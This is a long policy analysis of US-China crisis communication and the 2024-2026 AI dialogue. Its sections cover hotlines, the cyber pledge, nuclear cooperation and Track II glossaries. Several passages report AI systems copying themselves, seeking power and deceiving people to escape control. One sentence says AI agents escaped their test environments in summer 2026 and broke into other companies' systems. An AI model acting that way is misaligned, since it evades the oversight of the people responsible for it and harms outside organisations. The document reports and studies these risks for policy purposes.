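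On 4 February 2023 American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. Immediately after the shootdown, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister, but China declined (CNN, 2023). Its defence ministry said the shootdown had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023).

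The two failures call for different remedies. In 2001 Beijing had no round-the-clock office to take the call, and a well-run duty desk would have helped. By 2023 the telephones worked, both sides had practised on them for a decade, and they had added an annex on crisis communication, but China chose not to answer. The routine calls had shown that the office could answer, but not that it would when the leadership was angry. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* concluded that China was not interested in hotlines at all. That seems too strong, given the routine calls, but Beijing evidently expects an opponent to earn a conversation.

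It also matters whom a line connects. The Chinese defence minister has no operational command of forces and mostly handles contacts with foreigners, as the Congressional Research Service explained, so even if he had answered Austin's call, Austin would not have reached someone who could give orders. The same question applies to the AI incident channel announced in 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a habit of talking before the first emergency. That would be useful, but the balloon affair suggests that it would not be enough.

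### The cyber pledge

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking to gain an economic advantage. They did not renounce ordinary espionage. This agreement is the best measured of the steps between the two governments.

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be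 keeping its promise.

FireEye's analysts were more cautious about crediting the pledge, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and they suspected that Beijing had arranged it to avoid embarrassment. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. Some targets, such as navigation technology, could have served either commerce or the military, so an observer could not tell whether China had broken the pledge.

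The monthly figures are also incomplete because they count only the intrusions that FireEye knew about, mostly through its own customers. Companies often discover a break-in long after it begins, so a count for May 2016 published in June 2016 was bound to miss some. Even so, the decline had lasted two years, and late discovery would not explain all of it.

In May 2014, before the decline in Chinese cyberattacks began, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, its first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. John Carlin, who had led the department's work against economic espionage, centred his account of the decline on that indictment. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. A writer for Lawfare gave Xi more of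 the credit, arguing that he was already centralising the armed forces and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain, and that American exposure of hackers helped him do it. If so, the decline came from overlapping interests, with little coercion or trust.

If either explanation is right, Beijing was already cutting back for other reasons, so its restraint in the months after September 2015 is weak evidence that it keeps its word. The pledge may still have slowed a relapse. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, which it tied to China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the threat of sanctions had much less force than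 during the 2015 talks because tariffs were already in place.

### Nuclear security and science

Some technical cooperation has run into trouble on the American side, even though small steps should work best in areas like this, away from military confrontation.

In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry and a Chinese general set up a commission to help convert military industries to civilian work. The House National Security Committee complained the next year that the commission was helping Chinese firms with direct ties to the military, and Perry closed it in July 1996. In 1999 Congress barred the Pentagon from any contact that might expose the Chinese military to sensitive matters in 12 areas, including surveillance, military space operations and technology transfer, with exceptions for search and rescue and humanitarian work. The Congressional Research Service describes both episodes. A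 shared AI tool with any military user would have to comply with similar laws and withstand similar objections from Congress.

In the mid-1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories began to work with Chinese ones on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation returned in a safer form after President Hu Jintao offered to build a training centre at a summit on nuclear security in 2010. The two governments signed an agreement on the centre in January 2011, and it opened outside Beijing in March 2016 with equipment from the United States. It trains people to protect nuclear material and tests the technology for doing so.

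The work led to more cooperation of the same kind. China had supplied several countries with small research reactors that ran on uranium that could be used in a bomb. American and Chinese specialists helped convert the ones in Ghana and Nigeria to safer fuel, and the old fuel went back to China in 2017 and 2018. This spillover was useful, but it stayed within the protection of civilian material, where the two governments wanted the same thing and neither had to reveal anything about its own weapons.

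Nuclear weapons remained a separate matter. At a summit in 2006 the two presidents agreed to discuss them, but a year later a Pentagon official complained that the Chinese military still had not responded. In November 2023 the two countries held their first arms-control talks in several years. On 17 July 2024, eight years after the Beijing centre opened, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

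Advocates of AI cooperation like to cite nuclear cooperation as a precedent. In an opinion piece for China Daily, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, points to joint work by American and Soviet laboratories on nuclear security and reactor safety during the Cold War (Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*). He proposes similar work on AI failures, which he says would not require trust. The parallel is limited because most of the laboratory work on securing nuclear material came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia was short of money and no longer a rival. The programme with China in the 1990s is the closer match, and it ended in accusations of spying.

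The oldest agreement covers science and technology. President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. Government agencies make their own arrangements under it. One of these let American and Chinese health researchers study nearly 250,000 pregnancies in China, and they found that women who took folic acid had far fewer babies with defects of the brain and spine. Successive governments renewed the agreement, usually every five years. It outlasted the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of 2001.

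Growing rivalry over technology nearly ended the US-China Science and Technology Agreement, the longest-running technical cooperation between the two countries, and negotiators had to leave AI out to save it. The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. Republicans in Congress argued that it helped the Chinese military, and the Biden administration extended it for six months at a time while it negotiated. The agreement lapsed in August 2024. On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year renewal that covered only basic research between government agencies and added terms on researcher safety and data sharing. American officials said the renewal excluded critical technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

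### A Soviet agreement that lasted

American and Soviet warships also used to harass each other. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which barred captains from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks or interfering with its formations, and required them to signal their intentions. Each navy agreed to warn of dangerous activities on the high seas a few days ahead and to share information about collisions. Naval officers from both sides would meet every year to review complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

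Both navies shadowed each other across the oceans, so each had crews at risk and gained when the other behaved safely. The agreement did not address where warships were allowed to go, and it did not limit either side's forces. Admirals ran it with little publicity, so politicians had less to gain from cancelling a meeting.

The worst failure of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement came in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow denied that the Americans had any right to sail so close to its coast. The agreement's rules of conduct could not settle that dispute, and the two governments resolved it with a separate legal understanding in 1989. The dispute between the United States and China is much more like the Black Sea case than like most Soviet-American encounters, because it mostly concerns American forces near the Chinese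 coast.

Officers and analysts proposed a Chinese version in 2007 and again in 2009. Schriver replied that the 1998 agreement already was one, under a name that avoided echoes of the Cold War, and that the problem was China's lack of interest. Admiral Gary Roughead, who led the US Navy, objected in 2011 that a special agreement would define the relationship as hostile, and that every navy ought to follow the same rules. China's interest may be growing. Its naval vessels operated in the US exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2012, and a navy that sails far from home has more reason to want rules that protect its own ships.

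### Whether cooperation spread

Practice in one place did not carry over to another, even within a single navy. From December 2008, Chinese and American warships both fought pirates in the Gulf of Aden and spoke to each other there. But in February 2011 the commander of the US Seventh Fleet said Chinese ships ignored such calls in Asian waters. In the summer of 2014, China sent four ships to a large American-led exercise off Hawaii and an uninvited fifth to spy on it. The dangerous encounter with the American patrol plane came later in the month the exercise ended. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that year's exercise because of Chinese military building in the South China Sea.

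The steps that led to further cooperation did so on related subjects. Joint work on protecting nuclear material led to safer reactors in Africa, and meetings about collisions eventually produced rules about collisions. None of these cases shows technical cooperation leading the two governments to take up a subject on which their interests conflicted. Campbell drew much the same lesson in 2005, when he wrote that security ties could follow the wider relationship but not lead it.

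The Chinese military has long held a similar view, though it draws a different conclusion. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that the Americans wanted to work up from small contacts to strategic agreement, while the Chinese wanted strategic agreement before any activities. In 2011 Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, drew the same contrast as Xiao between Western and Chinese ideas of trust, so Xiao's point has some support from inside the military. The Chinese order of steps also offers an innocent explanation for some of the cancellations, since on this view small activities make little sense when the larger relationship has broken down.

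Political shocks interrupted nearly every effort that required officials to meet. Disputes over Taiwan led to most of the Chinese suspensions, and fear of helping China's military led to most of the American ones. Both are likely to recur during the life of any shared AI tool. The efforts that survived best drew little public attention or still served the government that was angry. In September 2024, two months after Beijing had suspended the arms-control talks, China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in decades. It gave Washington some notice, which the Pentagon welcomed. The notice also served Beijing, since an unannounced launch might have looked like an attack.

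## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

While official contacts stopped and restarted, experts outside government kept talking about AI. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Over the same period, the two governments held one official round of talks on AI, in May 2024. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel wrote that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogue series between China and the West.

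### How a series works

The Brookings–CISS dialogue is the best documented, partly because its organisers discussed it publicly in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In July 2019, at the World Peace Forum, a conference Tsinghua hosts in Beijing, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who led CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in neutral countries, and by video during the pandemic.

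Neither team speaks for its government, but both include people who know how their government works. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy, has led the American side. The Chinese side draws on a pool of more than 20 experts. Of the 14 people in its working group on terminology, two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and two are retired senior colonels. Because staff of a military university take part, the series is close to the border between Track II and Track 1.5.

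Most such meetings let participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not say who said it. Brookings and CISS were stricter at first and published nothing for several years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, said privacy took the pressure off the conversations, and dinners and side meetings mattered more than one might expect. The teams already knew each other when the pandemic forced them online.

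Early on, the two teams exchanged memos before meetings. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand these failures, they may conclude that China will deploy unsafe systems quickly and that the United States has to do the same. A Chinese memo that describes the failures accurately weakens that argument. However, it does not show that the Chinese military acts on this knowledge, because its writers do not buy the weapons.

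The teams also worked through imaginary crises, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon firing by accident. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. Later, Americans and Chinese played on mixed teams. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. These choices are modest evidence of the other country's concerns, but probably better evidence than a prepared speech, because people find it harder to stay on script in a game.

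Ideas from these dialogues reach officials mostly through the participants, who brief former colleagues or publish recommendations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Former officials, academics and industry experts talked off the record about semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. Their recommendations to both governments appear in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Officials can adopt text from such a document without having negotiated it, or ignore it without consequence.

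### Companies, scientists and nuclear specialists

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks, which covered AI risks and investment in safety research. The large Chinese AI companies did not take part, so the talks did not include the engineers who would have to make any changes to Chinese models.

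The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists, and each meeting ends with a consensus statement. Signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The dialogues are not strictly bilateral, since Bengio and Hinton work in Canada. At Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, the scientists asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for international bodies that could respond to AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they addressed deceptive AI systems that might escape human control. The signatures show that leading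 scientists in both countries are willing to endorse the same positions publicly.

Other dialogues have dealt with military questions. INHR, a non-profit organisation led by the former American diplomat Eric Richardson, has convened American and Chinese specialists on military AI. In 2021 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace released a joint report on how cyberattacks could disrupt the systems that control nuclear weapons (Jiang 2026). In March 2024 American and Chinese nuclear experts held their first in-person talks since the pandemic, according to Yuan's *US-China Nuclear Talks*.

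The nuclear talks showed that the meaning of an unwritten understanding can change. In earlier meetings, American scholars had said that the United States could accept being vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation, although it would not say so openly. In 2024 a prominent American scholar said it could accept retaliation with a few warheads but not with dozens or hundreds. In Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, the Chinese analyst Liu Chong called this a new definition of "mutual vulnerability". Both sides still used the phrase, but it no longer meant what the Chinese participants thought they had settled.

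CISS also runs a sister series with European experts and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. The series had four meetings in 2024 and 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). In February 2026 CISS met both Brookings and the Centre in Munich. CISS reported the following month that both agendas included the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

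### Two glossaries

The Brookings and CISS teams decided early that they needed to understand what each side meant by its terms. In 2022, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of work. Xiao, who helps run the Chinese side, said this success gave the teams confidence.

The American and Chinese teams chose a faster method than the nuclear powers: each wrote its own definitions of the same terms, and neither had to accept the other's. In Munich in February 2024 they compared the first six: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. By 30 August, when Brookings released the American list, each side had 26 entries. At the next Munich meeting, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and each side defined nine of them,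 according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 each side added an entry on "loss of control".

The list seems to lean on American military vocabulary. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) says Chinese has only a similar term for "chain of command" and a similar concept for "decision point". In the American military, a decision point is a time and place at which a commander expects to make an important decision. The Chinese entry describes a process in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, and makes a decision. A rule requiring a human at every decision point could therefore lead the two militaries to involve humans at different points.

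"Meaningful human control" is a more important case. The American entry in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapon's testing and the operators' training ensure effective control. The Chinese team notes that the phrase is "not an official military term" and takes it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike. An operator who approves every strike on a screen without understanding the target could satisfy the Chinese entry but not the American one, while the reverse might be true of an operator who makes a well-informed decision to launch a weapon that later picks its own target. The phrase is not official in the United States either, where a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate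 levels of human judgment".

The two teams also define autonomous weapons differently. Brookings uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. CISS follows a Chinese government paper that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves in ways people cannot predict. If a weapon has to meet all five conditions, as the text suggests, a ban on unacceptable weapons would cover very few real ones. A drone that chose its own targets would escape the ban if it had a working off switch. An American negotiator who heard that China wanted to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons might expect a much broader ban.

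Loss of control matters most for the AI incident channel. The American entry defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also counts any failure to operate as people intended. It includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists use AI to acquire that knowledge. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote it, suggests adapting the tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group.

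Suppose the two governments have promised to report any loss of control to each other, and terrorists then use an American model to design a nerve agent. Beijing could expect a call under the Chinese entry for "loss of control". Washington could decide that the model had followed its users' instructions, treat the case as misuse, and not report it. China would then think the United States had broken its promise, although no American official had meant to.

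Some differences would directly affect a shared AI tool. The Chinese entry on trustworthy AI says that transparency must not harm national interests, so a Chinese partner could promise a transparent system and still withhold some of its logs. The American entry has no such exception, although American agencies would surely want one. The American entry also says that nobody can yet measure how much users trust an AI system.

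The American thresholds for extreme risks are unusual. An event is catastrophic if it permanently harms at least 20% of a country's population or disables at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed ten million Americans, about 3% of the population, would not qualify unless it also did enormous damage in other ways. An event is existential if it does the same to the world, although most writers on the subject reserve that word for human extinction or something close to it. A published threshold is easier to dispute than a vague agreement that some risks are very serious.

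A vocabulary is a small joint product that outsiders can check. Most of the entries cite public sources, such as the Pentagon's dictionary, a Chinese military dictionary and a Chinese national standard. Readers can check whether a team quoted its own government accurately and, later, whether officials use the word in that sense. Mistakes do little harm, and the teams can correct them in the next edition. Each team also learns whether its partner delivers its share. Brookings published its nine risk terms on 15 March 2025, and CISS followed a week later. The two institutions published their entries on loss of control on the same day, judging by the date on the web page for Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

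These deliveries show that two research institutes can keep to a schedule, but not whether officials of either government could, since they did none of the work. Brookings states that none of its definitions is official and that government policy would override them. Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the two countries define its terms differently. When Chinese leaders call for "secure and controllable" AI, for example, they may want to protect users or to protect Chinese technology from foreign pressure. The glossaries cannot establish which meaning a minister intends, but they can help negotiators identify terms to clarify.

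### Influence on the governments

Participants most often cite the agreement on nuclear weapons as proof that the talks worked. Brookings wrote in April 2024 that both teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use the weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in Lima in November 2024. Kahl said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed something the participants had agreed on, and Forrest attributed the progress to the publication of a common glossary.

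Forrest's version does not fit the dates. By April 2024, the two teams had reached their nuclear understanding but had discussed only six terms, none of them about nuclear decisions. The glossary appeared four months later, and none of its 26 entries deals with who may order a nuclear strike. Talking about definitions may have helped the teams understand each other, but the published glossary was not the source of the principle.

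Kahl's more careful claim is possible but hard to confirm. The United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, so Washington did not need Chinese scholars to persuade it. It is less clear why Beijing agreed to say the same thing publicly. Chinese participants might have reported home that the Americans were serious and that China would give up little by making a statement. The official talks in May 2024 could have had the same effect, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, credits them. Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher who takes part in the dialogue, also goes straight from the official talks to the leaders' agreement in his account of the progress, and calls Track II a supplementary channel. No Chinese official seems to have publicly traced Beijing's decision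 to the unofficial talks.

Some writers also credit Track II with making official talks on AI possible. According to an article in China-US Focus, unofficial dialogues laid "an important foundation" for them. Brookings said it kept its dialogue discreet partly to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. The Brookings series started four years before Biden and Xi agreed on an official dialogue in November 2023, so it could have contributed. But by then the popularity of ChatGPT had also made AI an obvious subject for the two presidents to discuss.

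Unofficial proposals and official plans overlapped more in 2026. In a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl had suggested a joint classification of AI failures and incidents and standard procedures for contact when military AI has unintended effects. In May 2026 Xiao recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and in September the two governments agreed to set one up. They would probably have had reason to do so without these proposals, because over the summer AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

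The Chinese government's thinking about runaway AI has also come to resemble the scientists' statements. A 2025 framework from a Chinese standards committee, quoted by CISS, warns of systems that copy themselves, acquire outside resources and seek power. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had listed copying and power-seeking among their red lines. But researchers had been writing about both dangers for years, so Chinese officials could have learned of them elsewhere.

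There is better evidence that people close to the Chinese government listen to Track II participants. In September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, talked to core participants for an article about the next official meeting (Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The article said the two governments should first settle which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. The CISS and Brookings teams had already published two answers to the second question. It is unclear whether the negotiators have used either.

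### Doubts about the dialogues

Chinese participants have less room to disagree with their government than Americans do. The members of the terminology group who work at a military university are an obvious example. During the public discussion in January 2025, a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed. At first nobody answered, and then Schneider said that nobody present could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the participants were still waiting for China to do the same. Americans will not get an independent assessment of the Chinese military from these meetings.

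The Chinese participants' limited independence is less of a problem for someone who wants to know what Beijing might accept. An idea that a retired Chinese colonel defends in front of Americans has probably not alarmed anyone powerful in China. The Chinese participants also do not all express the same views. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. Xiao said that Chinese experts were fiercely debating the question.

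The same people also take part repeatedly. Five Chinese researchers wrote the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, and six wrote the March CISS report on terrorists and criminals. All of them were in the group that worked on the 2024 glossary. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, one Chinese participant in nuclear dialogues admits that scholars like him have somewhat narrower academic influence than others.

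A stable group has advantages, as the move to video meetings showed, but trust within it may not extend to newcomers, as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues. The dialogues may have built trust among a few dozen people without changing what a duty officer in Beijing or a congressional aide in Washington expects from the other country. Xiao similarly said that the talks had built trust "among our experts" but that tension between the governments had limited their progress.

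Kimmel compared this circle's expectations with those of people who have negotiated for a government. He asked seven former American officials and six people from Track II or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything. Kimmel drew most of the 13 people from his own contacts, so the numbers are only suggestive. Still, the former officials have watched official talks fail and may know more about what governments will sign.

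The software topic is the closest on Kimmel's list to joint use, because both countries run the same open-source programs and could in principle use AI to repair them. Kimmel expected this to require close cooperation.

Critics also say that dialogue can substitute for action. Kimmel notes that either government may want talks to look responsible or to delay binding rules. Seven years of Brookings–CISS meetings have not produced a commitment that binds either government. The best reply is that unofficial talks are meant to continue when governments will not meet. Official talks on AI risk stopped for two years after May 2024, and in that time the teams published their glossaries and met at least twice in Munich. When the governments returned to the subject, experts in both countries had already debated the basic questions, though this helps only if officials consult them.

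American officials may worry that the meetings give away valuable knowledge. The glossaries reveal almost nothing because they mostly quote public documents, but the memos on AI failures are more sensitive. A Chinese engineer could use an American explanation of a weakness to make Chinese systems safer, as the participants want, or to attack American ones. Kahl acknowledged the wider problem that AI software looks much the same in military and civilian networks, so a country that wanted to prove how it uses AI might have to reveal enough to help spies.

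Kahl therefore suggested that the two militaries exchange the principles and processes they use to test AI, but not the code. Each side can fairly easily keep to that limit while describing its own work. If they shared a tool, both would want to inspect the system itself, and the Americans would have to decide in advance which model they could safely let Chinese engineers take apart.

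## Government talks from Geneva in 2024 to the incident channel of 2026

The two governments took up AI four years after the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did. On 15 November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

### Geneva

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The bodies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry played supporting roles, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The agencies that usually negotiate technical AI rules did not lead. The article infers that Beijing mainly wanted to use the dialogue to steady the whole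 relationship, as it had once used climate talks.

The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Its leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, were specialists in the security risks of new technology such as AI, whereas the Chinese had sent diplomats who handled relations with the United States.

The two governments described the talks differently in the summaries they published afterwards. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and presented open communication about AI risks as part of "responsibly managing competition". They also said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs interprets as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive", tied them to what the presidents had agreed near San Francisco, and reported a strong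 objection to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include chip controls. They also wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, while the Americans spoke more loosely of building a "global consensus".

The talks produced no joint statement, and it is hard to see what one could have contained. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not negotiable, which ruled out China's main complaint, and China would not have signed a sentence about its own misuse of AI. With those subjects and the UN left out, the two sides could still have agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs some international governance, but both had already said so in November 2023 by signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk. Geopolitechs describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and argues that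 it was worthwhile for two such suspicious governments to sit down calmly at all.

The two governments later agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but it never took place, and neither seems to have explained why. Biden left office eight months after Geneva, and in 2025 President Trump's new tariffs started a trade war in which some duties reached 145%, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). According to Geopolitechs, the new administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks and cared more about chips and computing power. The Geneva dialogue also had little to keep it going, because it rested only on a promise between two presidents, one of whom had left office. The maritime talks were based on an agreement that called for regular meetings, which officials could return to after a quarrel.

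### The dialogue returns in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He wanted some, but said it was "a little hard" to agree on any "when we are competing with each other".

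Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He linked this to how fast the models were improving and mentioned Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. In Geneva the Americans had complained about China's own use of AI, but Bessent was now talking about terrorists and criminals, whom Beijing also fears.

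The first meeting, between Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng, took place on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reported that they discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Bessent called the talks successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry named He and Bessent as the lead officials and described their exchange as the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations.

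The ministry's wording marks a new arrangement without denying that the Geneva talks took place. A vice premier can promise far more than the head of a foreign ministry department can. AI now shares an agenda with tariffs and farm goods, which may protect the AI talks, because Beijing needs the trade talks and would find it awkward to cancel only the part about AI. But a dispute over tariffs could also delay talks about runaway software. The lead officials are economic policymakers, who would need engineers with them to discuss how a model escapes.

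Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days without reaching a formal AI agreement, Kelly and colleagues noted in the Institute for Security and Technology's article on a habit of talking. Each government instead published its own list of results, the White House on 25 September and the State Council, China's cabinet, a day later.

The two lists match almost word for word on AI, according to the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both say that the dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The differences are small, such as the American list's "SI" for "AI". The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would come "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier date. The State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish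 the dialogue and that the next exchange would come "in November".

Such differences hardly matter for the date of a meeting, though they would in a promise to report an accident "by" or "within" a certain hour. The similarity of the texts is more striking. In Geneva each government gave its own account of the meeting, and the two accounts overlapped only in part. In 2026 officials had evidently agreed on the sentences, apart from the name. But there are very few sentences, and none of them defines an incident.

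The governments kept military contact separate. They agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent spoke at a dinner in New York for the sixtieth anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" as well as for testing models. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), Xie called for cooperation as the main theme of the relationship and quoted the saying that the future is bright but the road is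 winding.

Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, and afterwards he described an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. China's foreign ministry wrote more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No public account of the meeting seems to describe progress on the incident channel.

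Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, partly online. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the meeting took place or produced anything.

That silence is a little surprising. Chinese and American officials held their first farm talks under the new Board of Trade on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced them the next day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade in Beijing* (2026). Both governments also published readouts promptly after the Geneva talks. If the AI round had gone ahead on 27 November and gone well, someone would probably have mentioned it within a week. Officials may have postponed it, or they may have met quietly and left the news for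 the presidents to announce when they meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

If the dialogue does meet, one possible topic is what developers must do before they release a system. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, that the dialogue should take this up next (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). The topic is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected.

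### The incidents behind the channel

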